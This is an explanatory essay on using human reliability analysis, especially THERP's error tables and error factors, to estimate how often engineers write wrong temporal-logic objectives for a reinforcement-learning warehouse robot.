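# Using human reliability analysis to estimate errors in writing formal AI objectives

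## Human error probabilities and formal objectives: the background

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people might make in a task and estimating how probable those errors are. Engineers developed it to study nuclear weapons work and then used it in nuclear power. Analysts later applied it to oil production and air traffic control. HRA usually produces a human error probability (HEP), which a risk analyst can compare with the failure probability of a component such as a pump.

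A formal specification is a statement of required behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Some AI researchers use one as the objective for an agent, so that the agent learns to satisfy a logical formula instead of collecting points that a programmer assigned by hand. Somebody has to write that formula, and if they make a mistake, the agent may learn to do something nobody wanted very reliably. It is unclear whether human reliability analysis (HRA) can estimate the probability of such a mistake, because most of its error probabilities are for reading meters, operating valves and following procedures.

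### Why reactor safety needed numbers for people

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely an accident is from the probabilities of the smaller events that would have to happen first. An analyst draws an event tree, which runs forward from an initial fault through the success or failure of each safety system. The analyst also draws a fault tree for each system, which runs backward from the system's failure to its possible causes. Every branch needs a probability. Boring (2012) explains in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* that engineering knowledge alone is usually enough to supply this probability for equipment, but not for an operator. Leaving out the operator's branch amounts to assuming that the operator never fails.

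The US Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) showed how much that assumption would hide. A valve that has to be open in an emergency can fail shut by itself, and fault trees usually included this cause. But a crew may also have closed it for a test, or an operator may have forgotten to reopen it afterwards, and the effect on the system is the same. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975), these other causes sometimes contributed far more to the probability of system failure than the hardware did. Human errors dominated a number of systems because their basic probabilities were larger than those of component failures.

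The same analysts considered accuracy to about an order of magnitude sufficient for risk assessment, but warned that their data might not be good enough for general reliability work. HRA was therefore developed for questions where an estimate like "somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01" was useful.

People also account for a large share of recorded events, though the percentage depends on how causes are counted. Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009), in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis in the Context*, cite industry data in which human performance problems accounted for 51% of 180 significant nuclear events in 1983 and 1984. They report the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's objection that the true share is higher, because people are also responsible for the deficient designs and badly made equipment involved in many of the other events. Forester and colleagues call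 an error latent if it has no immediate effect and matters only later, often when something else goes wrong. One of their examples is a control-room light at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The light showed the signal sent to a valve, not the valve's actual position. A wrong formula in an agent's objective would be a similar latent error.

### From weapons assembly to the 1983 handbook

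In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, Kelly and Boring (2009) date the first such analysis to the 1950s, when staff at Sandia, the American weapons laboratory in Albuquerque, studied human error in aircraft weapon systems. Alan Swain, a human-factors specialist at Sandia, presented an early version of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a Human Factors Society symposium in November 1962.

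*A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) sets out five steps. The analyst defines the system failure of interest, lists the human operations that bear on it, predicts an error rate for each, works out how those errors would affect the system, and then recommends changes and recalculates. Swain saw nothing basically new in this, since reliability engineers already did the same for hardware.

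Predicting the error rates was the hard step. Swain relied on field data and on the AIR Data Store, tables that the American Institute for Research had compiled from experiments. The compilers split each action into what a person perceives, decides and does, and assigned a probability of success to each feature of each part. The probability is 0.9992 for a label of four or five digits, 0.9999 for clear and concise labelling, and 0.9997 for print at least a fifth of an inch high. The product of the three is about 0.9988, so reading the label contributes an error probability of about 0.0012.

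People in the original experiments had erred far more often than that, so the compilers multiplied the experimental error rates by roughly 0.008 to allow for the difference between laboratory and workplace. Swain argued that a gap should be expected because university psychologists often design experiments to produce many errors, so that they need few subjects. Still, the estimates depend heavily on this one multiplier, which reduces the experimental rates more than a hundredfold. Swain acknowledged that the whole exercise took a lot of judgment, and called prediction "an art as well as a science". He also reported that Sandia's two human-factors specialists disagreed by no more than about 30 percent in their predictions, which is some evidence that they were consistent but not that either was right.

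Through the 1960s Swain's group gathered more data, mainly for weapons assembly. In 1969 Swain discussed nuclear power with Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø laboratory, and Swain and his colleague H. E. Guttmann later did the human reliability analysis for WASH-1400. The published study only summarized that analysis, and Swain and Guttmann (1980) acknowledged in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* that readers had trouble seeing where the numbers came from. They intended the handbook to fill that gap. The 1980 version was a draft for comment, and the final edition followed in 1983.

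Swain and Guttmann wrote in the draft that they had concentrated on calibration, maintenance and selected control-room tasks, and had not studied some others, including the use of computer systems. They described most of their HEPs as derived data, meaning that they had extrapolated them from related (sometimes only marginally related) measures of performance or used their own best judgment. In 2008 Swain told Boring that the tables were "not written in stone", and that the failure to collect harder data had been a disappointment.

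Despite these caveats, THERP is still in use. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the techniques that analysts use, and still names scarce data as an obstacle. Boring regards every later method as either a refinement of THERP or an attempt to fix its shortcomings, and cites a 2009 review that identified 39 distinct methods. As they did in the reactor years, analysts still mostly apply HRA to existing systems. By Boring's account, they seldom use it in early design, which is when someone would write an agent's objective.

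### What a human error probability measures

Swain and Guttmann define the quantity as a fraction:

HEP = (number of errors of a given type) / (number of opportunities for that error)

If technicians reopen valves 1,000 times after maintenance and leave three of them shut, the human error probability (HEP) for that error is 0.003. HEPs are measured per opportunity, not per hour. For skilled actions, Boring gives typical nominal HEPs of around 0.001 to 0.01, which analysts then adjust for the situation. Swain and Guttmann preferred to use actual error counts for the task. Where none existed, they accepted a count from another task that made similar demands on a person, or a judgment.

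They defined an error as any action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, and the term implied no blame. They excluded sabotage but included deliberate actions that the operator wrongly believes are right. An error does not have to cause damage. Spilling a cup of coffee in the control room is an error even if the coffee lands on the floor instead of the control panel.

There are two reasons to doubt any single HEP: people and conditions vary, and the analyst may have misjudged the typical value. Analysts commonly express both doubts together with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the HEP follows the ordinary bell curve. They describe its width by an error factor (EF), the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. Dividing the median by the EF gives the 5th percentile, and multiplying gives the 95th. With a median of 0.003 and an EF of 5, the bounds are

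0.003 / 5 = 0.0006 and 0.003 × 5 = 0.015,

so the analyst thinks it 90% likely that the HEP lies between 0.0006 and 0.015. The top of that range is 25 times the bottom.

The curve has a long tail on the high side, which pulls the mean above the median. Here the logarithm has a standard deviation of ln 5 / 1.645, or about 0.98, so the mean is 0.003 × exp(0.98² / 2), or about 0.0048. Someone who uses the median to calculate expected losses will understate them by more than a third. For large HEPs, the lognormal can also give probabilities above 1. A median of 0.3 with the same error factor would have an upper bound of 1.5. Swain and Guttmann's own bounds were not always the same factor above and below the best estimate. One example in the draft is .01 (.002 to .02), where the lower bound is a factor of five below the best estimate but the upper bound is only a factor of two above it, so no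 single error factor can reproduce both.

### Slips, mistakes and levels of work

Pressing the wrong button and misunderstanding an accident can both have an HEP, but they are different sorts of failure. In a slip, as Forester and colleagues use the term, a person intends the right action and carries out a wrong one, such as turning the switch next to the correct one. In a lapse the person forgets the action altogether. A mistake lies further back, in the plan. At Three Mile Island the operators believed that the reactor system was filling up with water, so they cut off the emergency cooling; they did what they meant to do, and it was the wrong thing. (Forester and colleagues treat deliberate rule-breaking without harmful intent separately, as a violation.)

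This distinction is related to Rasmussen's classification of work by how much thought it takes. Skill-based work is almost automatic, like an experienced driver braking at a red light. In rule-based work, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored procedure. In knowledge-based work, no stored procedure applies, so the person has to reason the problem through, often by trial and error. Slips and lapses occur mainly in skill-based work, and mistakes mainly in the other two kinds.

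Two of the differences that Forester and colleagues tabulate, adapting the psychologist James Reason, matter for estimation. People usually catch their own slips quickly, but they have trouble noticing their own mistakes and often need someone else to point them out. Errors in skill-based and rule-based work are largely predictable, while those in knowledge-based work vary. According to Forester and colleagues, the early methods that grew out of Swain and Guttmann's work concentrated on failures such as selecting the wrong control or missing a step in a procedure. Analysts began to model misunderstanding seriously only after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

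### A warehouse robot and its formula

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting its behaviour to raise the score. Suppose a company wants to train a warehouse robot this way. The robot should deliver what people order, and it should never be in the loading bay together with a person. An engineer writes these wishes as two formulas:

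G(order → F delivered)

G ¬(in_bay ∧ person_in_bay)

The language is linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. One can picture the robot's working life as a long row of snapshots. In each snapshot four plain statements are either true or false: there is an order (order), a delivery has taken place (delivered), the robot is in the bay (in_bay), a person is in the bay (person_in_bay). The other symbols combine these statements:

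- G, "always": what follows is true in this snapshot and in every later one.
- F, "eventually": what follows is true in this snapshot or in at least one later one.
- → means "if … then", and counts as true whenever the "if" part is false.
- ¬ means "not".
- ∧ means "and".

The first formula means that whenever there is an order, a delivery happens at that moment or later. The second means that the robot and a person are never in the bay at the same time. The robot has to satisfy both.

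To train a robot on such formulas, researchers commonly translate them into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks whether the robot is on course to satisfy them or has already broken one. They then derive the reward from the automaton's state. Given a good enough model of the warehouse, they can also calculate the probability that the trained robot satisfies the formulas. Even if that calculation is correct, the robot may not do what the company wants, for example because F sets no deadline.

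Writing even these two lines draws on all three of Rasmussen's levels. Typing the brackets is skill-based. Recognising "whenever this, eventually that" as a stock pattern and filling it in is rule-based, and deciding what the company means by a delivery may well be knowledge-based. A single HEP for "writing the formula" would not distinguish between these tasks.

A numerical estimate is still useful because a guarantee that a robot satisfies a formula is only as good as the formula. Let ε be the probability that the trained robot violates the formulas, and p the probability that the formulas fail to capture what the company wanted. Unwanted behaviour requires at least one of these failures, so its probability is at most ε + p. Suppose training and checking have reduced ε to 0.0001, and p is 0.003, the median from the lognormal example. The bound is then 0.0031, and nearly all of it comes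 from errors in writing the formulas. Reducing ε tenfold would lower the bound only to 0.00301. Even if p were 0.0006, the bottom of the 90% range, it would contribute six times as much to the original bound as ε.

As in the WASH-1400 valve example, the human term is much larger than the hardware term. The result is an upper bound, since a wrong formula may happen to do no harm. The 0.003 is only a stand-in that did not come from observing people write formulas.

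## Defining the error and dividing the writing task into steps

To replace the stand-in value of 0.003 with a real estimate, an analyst must first define the error whose probability is being estimated. Bell and Swain (1983) explain how to do this with THERP in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*. The analyst visits the plant, identifies the human actions that matter to its safety, breaks those actions into small steps and lists the possible errors at each step before looking up any probabilities.

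### The human failure event

Risk analysts call the failure whose probability they want to estimate a human failure event. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Definitions of Human Failure Events in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2014) uses the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' definition, in which a component, system or function fails or becomes unavailable because somebody did nothing or did the wrong thing. This defines the event by its effect on the plant, so many different errors can lead to the same event.

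Nuclear analysts usually work from the top down. They start with equipment that could fail and ask whether a person could cause the failure. Human-factors specialists in the oil industry often work from the bottom up. They study a task and then pick out the errors that could affect safety. Boring points out that the two approaches should identify the same events but may not. The top-down approach tends to find omissions, because a written procedure lists every step that someone could skip. It is much harder to list all the wrong things someone could do instead, and most errors in writing a formula are of that kind.

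A company training a warehouse robot probably has no risk model to supply the event ready-made. *Defining Human Failure Events for Petroleum Applications of Human Reliability Analysis* (2015) describes analysts in the same position, who have difficulty describing human actions at the right level of detail, and offers them seven steps for building events out of a task analysis. For the robot, a first attempt at the event might be:

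*The engineer submits formulas that permit behaviour the company does not want, or forbid behaviour it does want, and nobody corrects them before training begins.*

A mismatch of this kind is an authoring error. This definition fixes when an error counts and excludes failures of the training itself, which belong to ε in the bound ε + p. Bell and Swain usefully restrict errors to actions that could make some desired state of the system less likely. An engineer who writes ¬F(in_bay ∧ person_in_bay) instead of G ¬(in_bay ∧ person_in_bay) has therefore made no error, since the same histories satisfy both formulas.

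### Breaking the work into steps

For the task analysis, Bell and Swain have the analyst question someone who does the job until the analyst could do it too, or at least follow it completely. This is partly to learn what words mean at that plant. In their worked example, to "verify" a valve meant to check its position and correct it if it was wrong. The analyst then fills in a table with a row for each action, noting the equipment, its location, the cues available and the likely errors.

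Bell and Swain's example is the response to a small leak of reactor coolant. At one point the operators adjust four valves, using four switches in a group. The operators think of this as a single task, so Bell and Swain list one omission (forgetting all four) instead of four separate ones. Coloured tape marks off the group, which makes an operator unlikely to go to the wrong group. But a similar switch sits beside the last of the four, so Bell and Swain list choosing that switch by mistake. They list no selection error for a valve that stands alone in a stairwell. If an analyst doubts whether an error is worth including, Bell and Swain recommend keeping it and testing how much it changes the result.

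An engineer writing formulas has no control panel and often no written procedure. Bell and Swain warn that questioning someone about their work takes far more effort when there is no procedure. One plausible breakdown of the writing task has six steps, although a published THERP analysis of software requirements uses eight tasks.

| Step | What the engineer does for the robot | Errors to list |
|---|---|---|
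| 1. Decide what is wanted | Asks the company what the robot should and should not do | Misses a requirement; leaves a case undecided |
| 2. State it in structured English | Writes "whenever there is an order, a delivery eventually happens" | Uses a word with two readings, such as "until" |
| 3. Define the propositions | Connects "delivered" to a sensor or a database record | Makes "delivered" true when the parcel leaves the shelf |
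| 4. Write the formula | Writes G(order → F delivered) | Omits, adds or confuses an operator; misplaces a bracket |
| 5. Check it | Reads the formula back and tries it on examples | Skips the check; sees the intended formula instead of the written one |
| 6. Enter it in the training tool | Retypes the formula in the tool's own notation | Submits an old version; misunderstands a keyword |

Entering the formula is more than a clerical step, because the writer can misunderstand the notation. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how students and researchers understand LTL. Some of their students used a tool whose keyword for "in the next state" was "after", and enough of them misunderstood it that the instructors renamed it "next_state".

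Checking is a chance to recover from an error, so Bell and Swain would leave its benefit out of the first calculation. If an error doesn't matter even when nobody catches it, the analyst doesn't need to work out who might have caught it.

### Three ways to get the robot's formulas wrong

Suppose the engineer means to write G(order → F delivered) but leaves off the outer G:

order → F delivered

The formula now applies only to an order in the first snapshot. If there is none, the "if" part is false and the whole formula is true, whatever happens afterwards. A robot that never delivers anything would satisfy it on any day that begins without an order. Leaving the G out of the safety formula would be worse, because the robot and a person would have to be apart only at the moment the system starts.

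The error could be a slip, like skipping a word when typing, or a misconception, which Greenman and colleagues define as a wrong idea about the subject. For example, an engineer might believe that a formula applies at every moment even without a G. The written formula looks the same in either case. To separate misconceptions from other errors, the researchers had 11 students explain their reasoning aloud as they answered.

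"Until" gives rise to another misconception. Suppose the company adds a rule that the robot stays out of the bay until a supervisor clears it, and the engineer writes

¬in_bay U cleared

The operator U ("strong until") means that the right-hand side happens eventually and that the left-hand side holds up to that point. If the supervisor never gives clearance, the robot violates this formula even by staying out of the bay forever. If it can reach the clearance button, training on the formula will reward pressing it. The company wanted "weak until", W, which does not require the clearance ever to come:

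¬in_bay W cleared = (¬in_bay U cleared) ∨ G ¬in_bay

where ∨ means "or". An engineer who thinks that U already has the weak meaning will probably repeat the error in other formulas, and rereading them will not help. Greenman and colleagues also found people who believed that in "x U y", x has to stop being true once y becomes true. Someone with that belief would take the robot's rule as an order to enter the bay as soon as the supervisor clears it.

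An engineer can also understand the logic perfectly, make no slip, and still write the wrong objective. For example, G(order → F delivered) looks correct, but it is true if orders arrive at snapshots 1, 2 and 3 and a single delivery follows at snapshot 9. Each order has a delivery after it, even though two customers may have received nothing. The formula would still be true if the delivery came a year later. No finite recording can show that the robot has broken it, since a delivery might come after the recording ends.

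To repair the formula, the engineer would need a deadline and a separate proposition for each order. But the company may never have mentioned a deadline or thought about one. Comparing the formula with the English sentence from step 2 would not reveal the gap, because the two agree.

The dropped G, if it is a slip, resembles the errors that early HRA was designed for. The wrong "until" and the missing deadline are harder to analyze because they come from wrong or incomplete thinking. Boring wrote in 2014 that analysts still had no widely accepted way to handle wrong actions other than slips and lapses.

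### Errors per what?

An analyst can count the opportunities for error in a set of formulas in several ways, and a poor choice can make the error estimate badly wrong. Boring and Gertman (2016) illustrate this with a piano performance in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*. THERP gives an HEP of 0.003 to 0.01 per operation for routine repetitive tasks. The first movement of Mozart's piano concerto K.453 has 3,996 critical keystrokes, so a pianist with that error rate would play between 12 and 40 wrong notes per performance. Concert pianists do much better, presumably because they play a practised phrase as one unit rather than as separate operations.

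The operators in a formula are a little like the pianist's keystrokes. Consider a larger project with 25 requirements, for which the engineer writes 40 formulas with five operators each. If errors are independent and a single one is enough to spoil the project, the probability of at least one error in n opportunities is 1 − (1 − HEP)ⁿ. An HEP of 0.003 then means very different things:

| Unit to which the 0.003 applies | Opportunities in the project | Probability of at least one error |
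|---|---|---|
| Operator | 200 | 45% |
| Formula | 40 | 11% |
| Requirement | 25 | 7% |
| Project | 1 | 0.3% |

The p in the bound ε + p is a project-level probability that covers all the formulas together. Using a per-formula HEP for p without converting it will make the objective look much safer than it is.

The conversion depends on where the errors come from. Suppose that the HEP per formula is 0.05 and each project has ten formulas. If the errors are slips scattered at random, about 40% of projects will contain at least one. If they all come from the 5% of engineers who misunderstand an operator and get every formula wrong, only 5% of projects will contain errors, but all ten formulas in those projects will be wrong.

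HRA has no general rule for making this choice. Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) complain in *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events* that the standard definition of a human failure event does not specify how many tasks it contains. This ambiguity contributed to large differences between analysts in a European comparison of HRA methods in the 1980s, and the organisers needed three rounds before the teams were analysing the same thing. Levine, Al-Douri and colleagues still find in *Identifying human failure events for human reliability analysis* that methods differ significantly in how they identify these events, which makes their results hard to compare.

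Combining the HEPs of individual steps into one for a whole event can also change the estimate a great deal. Boring and colleagues simulated a power failure at a nuclear plant, with about 25 procedure steps in each event. They tried the maximum, the median and the mean of the step HEPs as the HEP of the whole event. In one event, every step had an HEP of about 0.0028, so all three methods gave that same value. If any one failed step were enough to cause the event, and the steps were independent, the probability would be about 0.07. Averaging may suit a procedure in which people can make up for a missed step, but it does not suit a formula, where one wrong operator is often enough to change the meaning.

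There is a good case for counting errors per requirement rather than per formula. As long as somebody has a complete list of requirements, this will catch a safety formula that the engineer forgot to write, which a count per formula would miss. The analyst should still record the step at which each error arose. Boring and colleagues favour the individual task as the basic unit of HRA partly because a designer can do more with a specific error than with a failure rate for a whole block of work.

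### The missing standard of correctness

Counting errors also requires a way to recognise them. Most of the definitions of human error that Kelly and Boring give compare what a person did with something fixed beforehand, such as a prescribed act or an accepted norm. In a plant this is often straightforward, because if the procedure requires an open valve, anyone can check whether it is open. For the robot, the standard is what the company wanted, which may exist only in a manager's head. The company may not yet have a preference about whether one delivery can cover three orders.

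The most exact substitute is a reference formula written by an expert. A program can check whether two formulas are true of exactly the same histories, even if they are written differently, and Greenman and colleagues graded many of their answers this way. This check would catch both the dropped G and the wrong "until". However, the reference formula reflects only one person's reading of the English. For the phrase "Blue will turn on", the researchers expected F(Blue), meaning that a blue light is on now or later. Some students wrote (not Blue) and F(Blue), which requires the light to be off at first. The researchers considered this reasonable, labelled such answers separately and reworded questions for the next round. An expert who had not thought about deadlines would also write a reference formula without one, and the engineer's incomplete formula would pass.

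Labelled traces avoid some of this. A trace is a sequence of snapshots, and the company can mark each trace as acceptable or unacceptable without knowing any logic. The engineer's formula should accept the first group and reject the second. To label a trace with three orders and one delivery, the company would have to decide whether one delivery is enough. But different formulas can agree on every trace in a set and disagree elsewhere. For example, if no trace contains more than one order, the labels cannot show whether each order needs its own delivery. Researchers are still studying how well examples can identify a formula, as in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026). People can also misread traces. Some of Greenman and colleagues' students had trouble with traces printed as text, and the researchers later switched to pictures.

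A panel of experts could judge each formula directly. Two researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study did something similar when they sorted wrong answers by type. After eight rounds of practice and 18 significant revisions to their categories, they labelled 28 formulas independently and reached a kappa of 0.91. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) That is impressive, but they already knew what each question was supposed to mean, whereas a panel judging the robot's formulas would have to guess what the company meant. Experts can also all miss the same error. The study began after two of the researchers heard a roboticist give an introduction to LTL that contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it, though some of the audience knew LTL.

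The remaining option is to wait and see what goes wrong. Failures in use show which errors matter, but they give a poor count of errors. Kelly and Boring reproduce a review of 37 events at nuclear plants that identified 19 design deficiencies as latent errors. Investigators looked for those deficiencies because something had already happened, so we can't tell from the review how many similar ones had caused no trouble. The robot could run for years without trouble on a formula missing its G if every working day began with an order and the robot kept delivering as it had learned to in training. After a delivery arrives a week late, the company may also sincerely believe that it had always wanted a deadline, whether or not it had.

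Of these standards, traces labelled by the company seem the most useful for an HEP, provided they include awkward cases. The human failure event can then be defined in a way that people can count: *for a given requirement, the formula submitted for training disagrees with the company's label on at least one trace in a set agreed beforehand.* The set for the robot should include a day that begins without an order, a day on which the supervisor never gives clearance, and the three orders with one delivery. If the company cannot agree on a label for one of these, the analyst should record an open question about the requirement and leave it out of the HEP until the company decides.

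## The error tables in THERP and the rows that come closest to writing a specification

In Bell and Swain's procedure, the analyst lists the possible errors at each step, then assigns each error a nominal HEP, the value before any adjustment for the particular situation. In THERP these values come from the tables in Chapter 20 of the handbook. The tables are old, but Boring and Gertman still included them in their 2016 course for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No table covers writing logic, so the analyst has to find the nearest row for each of the engineer's six steps and decide whether it is near enough.

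### What is in Chapter 20

The chapter is a quick reference to HEPs that Swain and Guttmann derive elsewhere in the handbook. They group most of the tables by what people do in a plant: reading and recording displays, inspecting equipment, operating switches and valves, and following oral or written instructions. Other tables give adjustments to the HEPs for stress and inexperience, or suggested bounds for tasks the handbook does not cover.

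Many rows are specific to control panels. For example, when an operator has to pick one switch from a group of switches that differ only in their labels, the HEP for picking the wrong one is 0.003, with bounds of 0.001 and 0.01. It falls to 0.001 if the designer grouped the switches by function, and to 0.0005 if lines drawn on the panel show how the switches connect.

Each HEP is the probability of making the error, even if the person corrects it at once. Swain and Guttmann's example is a driver with an HEP of 0.01 for putting the car key in upside down. Starting the car three times a day, the driver will do this about once a month and will always notice, but the HEP is still 0.01. In the robot's formulas, only errors that remain when the engineer submits the formulas count, so a value straight from the tables will be too high until the analyst allows for correction.

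The tables assume average industrial conditions and experienced staff. HRA analysts use the term performance shaping factor (PSF) for a condition, such as time pressure or training, that raises or lowers an HEP. Swain and Guttmann supply multipliers for two of them, stress and skill:

| Stress | Step-by-step task, experienced | Step-by-step task, novice | Dynamic task, experienced | Dynamic task, novice |
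|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Moderately high | × 2 | × 4 | × 5 | × 10 |

A dynamic task requires the person to keep interacting with the system and making decisions. If writing formulas counts as dynamic, an engineer who is new to LTL would have an HEP of 0.006 instead of 0.003, or 0.03 when a deadline is close. The multipliers rest on the handbook writers' judgment. They also apply to novices who have already qualified for a job and have less than six months in it. For a control-room operator, qualifying meant three years of plant experience, whereas an engineer may write a first LTL formula after an afternoon's reading.

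### Where the numbers came from

Swain and Guttmann ranked their sources by relevance, with nuclear plants first, followed by plant simulators, the process industries, similar jobs elsewhere (including the military), experiments with real tasks, and university experiments with artificial ones. The less relevant sources generally had more data. Hardly anyone had recorded HEPs in nuclear plants. Operators reported incidents to the regulator, but those reports didn't include the number of opportunities for error or the errors that somebody had caught in time.

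Swain and Guttmann based the table value for reading a meter on an experiment. British naval petty officers read power meters aloud from 30 inches away and made 60 errors in 2,520 readings, a rate of 0.024. The experimenters counted a reading as wrong if it was off by more than one digit. Other work suggested that allowing one more digit would reduce errors about tenfold, and plant staff seldom need such exact readings. Swain and Guttmann therefore divided the rate by ten to get 0.0024, then rounded up to 0.003 because some people read meters from farther away.

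Writing a formula is more like reading a digital display than reading a meter. A meter reading can be nearly right, but a wrong digit is always an error, and a safety formula without its G is a different requirement. In the experiment that Swain and Guttmann used for digital displays, people misread, misremembered or miswrote the time on a digital clock four times in 800, a rate of 0.005. Swain and Guttmann reduced this to 0.001 for reading alone, partly because an operator could take time and look again. They had no measurement of how much looking again helps, though the reduction sounds reasonable.

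Many rows have less evidence behind them than this. Where data were missing, Swain and Guttmann asked two or three people who knew the task well, and in many cases judgment was the only source. Jeffrey Julius, a risk consultant who defends the method, however, counts it among THERP's strengths that its HEPs are based on empirical data (*Is THERP Still Relevant after 60 Years?*, 2022). The HEPs usually do start from some data, but the meter and clock rows each depend on an adjustment as large as the effect an analyst might want to study.

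The value 0.003 appears repeatedly, as the HEP for misreading a meter, choosing the wrong labelled switch, leaving out a step of a long checklist and writing an item incorrectly. An older data bank suggested 0.002 for the switch error, which Swain and Guttmann raised to allow for the difficulty of relating controls to their functions in a real plant. Most entries in the tables are round values such as 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, which are about equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, so 0.003 is best read as "between one in a thousand and one in a hundred". That precision fits Swain and Guttmann's stated aim in the draft, which was to provide HEPs good enough to compare designs and procedures within a plant and to make gross comparisons between plants.

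### Writing an item down

The row closest to what the engineer does is in a short table on preparing written procedures, which became Table 20-5 in the 1983 edition. In the 1980 draft Swain and Guttmann give two values:

| Error | HEP | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting an item | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Writing an item incorrectly | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

The bounds correspond to an error factor of about 3. "Written procedures" means any written material, including the tags workers hang on valves, so a requirements document would qualify. But according to the table's introduction, errors of "providing incomplete or misleading information are not addressed in this handbook."

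That sentence excludes most of what can go wrong with the robot's formulas. If the engineer leaves off the outer G by a slip, the row for omitting an item applies. That row doesn't cover the formula with no deadline, because the engineer wrote down every item they had in mind, but the requirement was incomplete. An engineer who writes U believing that it means "weak until" has also written what they intended, and the result misleads anyone who knows the logic. An analyst who applies 0.003 to either error is using the table for a kind of error it excludes.

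Chapter 20 contains one row that resembles the "until" error, though in a different setting. Most people expect a control to turn a certain way, and designers sometimes build one that turns the other way. Swain and Guttmann put the HEP for turning an ordinary control in the wrong direction at 0.0005. When the control goes against a strong expectation, the HEP is 0.05 in normal operation and 0.5 under high stress. The U operator similarly goes against the expectations of someone who reads it as the everyday "until". The hundredfold increase is a useful warning about notation, but 0.05 is not an estimate for U, because plant operators can often see from an instrument that they have turned a control the wrong way, while someone writing a formula gets no such feedback.

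Of the tasks in the tables, arithmetic is the closest to working with symbols under fixed rules. The HEP for a simple calculation is 0.01 in the procedures table. In a list carried over from WASH-1400, it is 0.03 for someone who checks the result but does not redo the calculation on a fresh sheet. Either value may suit writing a formula better than 0.003, which fits filling in a tag. Writing a formula with nested operators is arguably more like doing a calculation, because the writer has to keep track of what each operator applies to.

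### The default of 0.003

When no row fits, analysts using THERP commonly fall back on 0.003 for an omission or a commission (doing something wrong, as opposed to leaving it out). This is the same value that has stood in for p in the bound ε + p. Its source is the WASH-1400 list, which Swain and Guttmann still regarded as valid and reproduced for cases not covered elsewhere. The list has three general entries:

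- 0.003 for a general error of commission, such as misreading a label and so selecting the wrong switch.
- 0.003 for omitting an item in the middle of a procedure.
- 0.01 for an omission when no display in the control room shows the status of the missing item.

The analyst still has to choose which row applies to a dropped G. It could count as an omission from the middle of a task (0.003 per formula) or as an omission that nothing on the screen reveals (0.01). For the project with 40 formulas, using the higher rate raises the probability of at least one error from 11% to 33%.

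The bounds are also a matter of choice. For tasks outside the handbook, Swain and Guttmann suggest dividing and multiplying an HEP of this size by 3, or by up to 5, if the work is a routine step-by-step procedure, and by 10 if the person interacts with a changing system. A factor of 3 gives the default of 0.003 a range of 0.001 to 0.009, and a factor of 10 gives it a range of 0.0003 to 0.03. Both ranges describe experienced people and assume that 0.003 is the right centre for the task, and widening the range does not help if the centre is wrong.

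### Diagnosis and the clock

Deciding what the company wants is mostly a matter of judgment, and the 1980 draft has no HEP for judgment. Swain and Guttmann explained that too few cases were on record. They also doubted that judgment was a sound category, since investigators had often blamed it when the cause was a confusing display or a bad procedure. They wrote that nobody could formulate such HEPs until plants and simulators supplied much more data on decision-making.

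The final edition nevertheless includes a diagnosis table, Table 20-3, which gives the probability that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event a given time after it begins. At 60 minutes, the HEP is 0.0001, with an error factor of 30. Idaho National Laboratory later applied THERP's rows to software requirements. An engineer deciding what a robot should do seems to have at least an hour, so the comparable rows would be those for 60 minutes or more.

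An error factor of 30 is very wide. The bounds are

0.0001 / 30 = 0.0000033 and 0.0001 × 30 = 0.003,

so the top of the range is 900 times the bottom. The mean of the lognormal distribution is about 0.00085, more than eight times the median. Julius lists the time curve among the parts of THERP that need improvement, and notes that the method itself recognises it as "wildly speculative". He also lists the lack of a cognitive model, meaning an account of how the operator reaches a conclusion.

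In this kind of analysis, "diagnosis" means only recognising which of several known events is happening. In an exercise Kelly and Boring set their students, coolant leaks from the reactor's high-pressure system into a low-pressure one, and a radiation alarm sounds in an adjoining building. The alarm is the condition for switching from the general emergency procedure to the one for a leak outside the containment, and the operator succeeds by making that switch. Somebody has already worked out the possible events, the signal for each and the response to it.

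Failure should become less likely with time in that setting for three reasons. First, people recover from the initial shock. The WASH-1400 list treats an operator as almost certain to fail in the first minute of an extreme emergency, then gives an HEP of 0.9 after five minutes, 0.1 after thirty and 0.01 after several hours. Second, help arrives. For an abnormal event, Swain and Guttmann assume that one operator is at the panels for the first five minutes, that a shift supervisor then joins, and that a third operator joins after twenty minutes. Third, the instruments keep showing the state of the plant, so a crew with the wrong explanation keeps seeing evidence against it.

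None of this applies to an engineer at a desk, who has no shock to recover from, no extra staff coming to help, and no alarm that sounds when a formula lacks a deadline. Someone who believes that U means "weak until" will still believe it an hour later, and nothing in the handbook suggests that such a misconception fades with time. Even in a plant, time does not always help. Swain and Guttmann point out that people at Three Mile Island were still making wrong diagnoses more than two hours into the accident, although several more staff had arrived by then.

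The diagnosis row would suit a later stage of the project better. If the engineer runs the trained robot in simulation and sees it stand still all day, there is a symptom to diagnose, and more time probably improves the chance of finding the cause. The match still isn't exact, because the crew has prepared procedures and the engineer does not.

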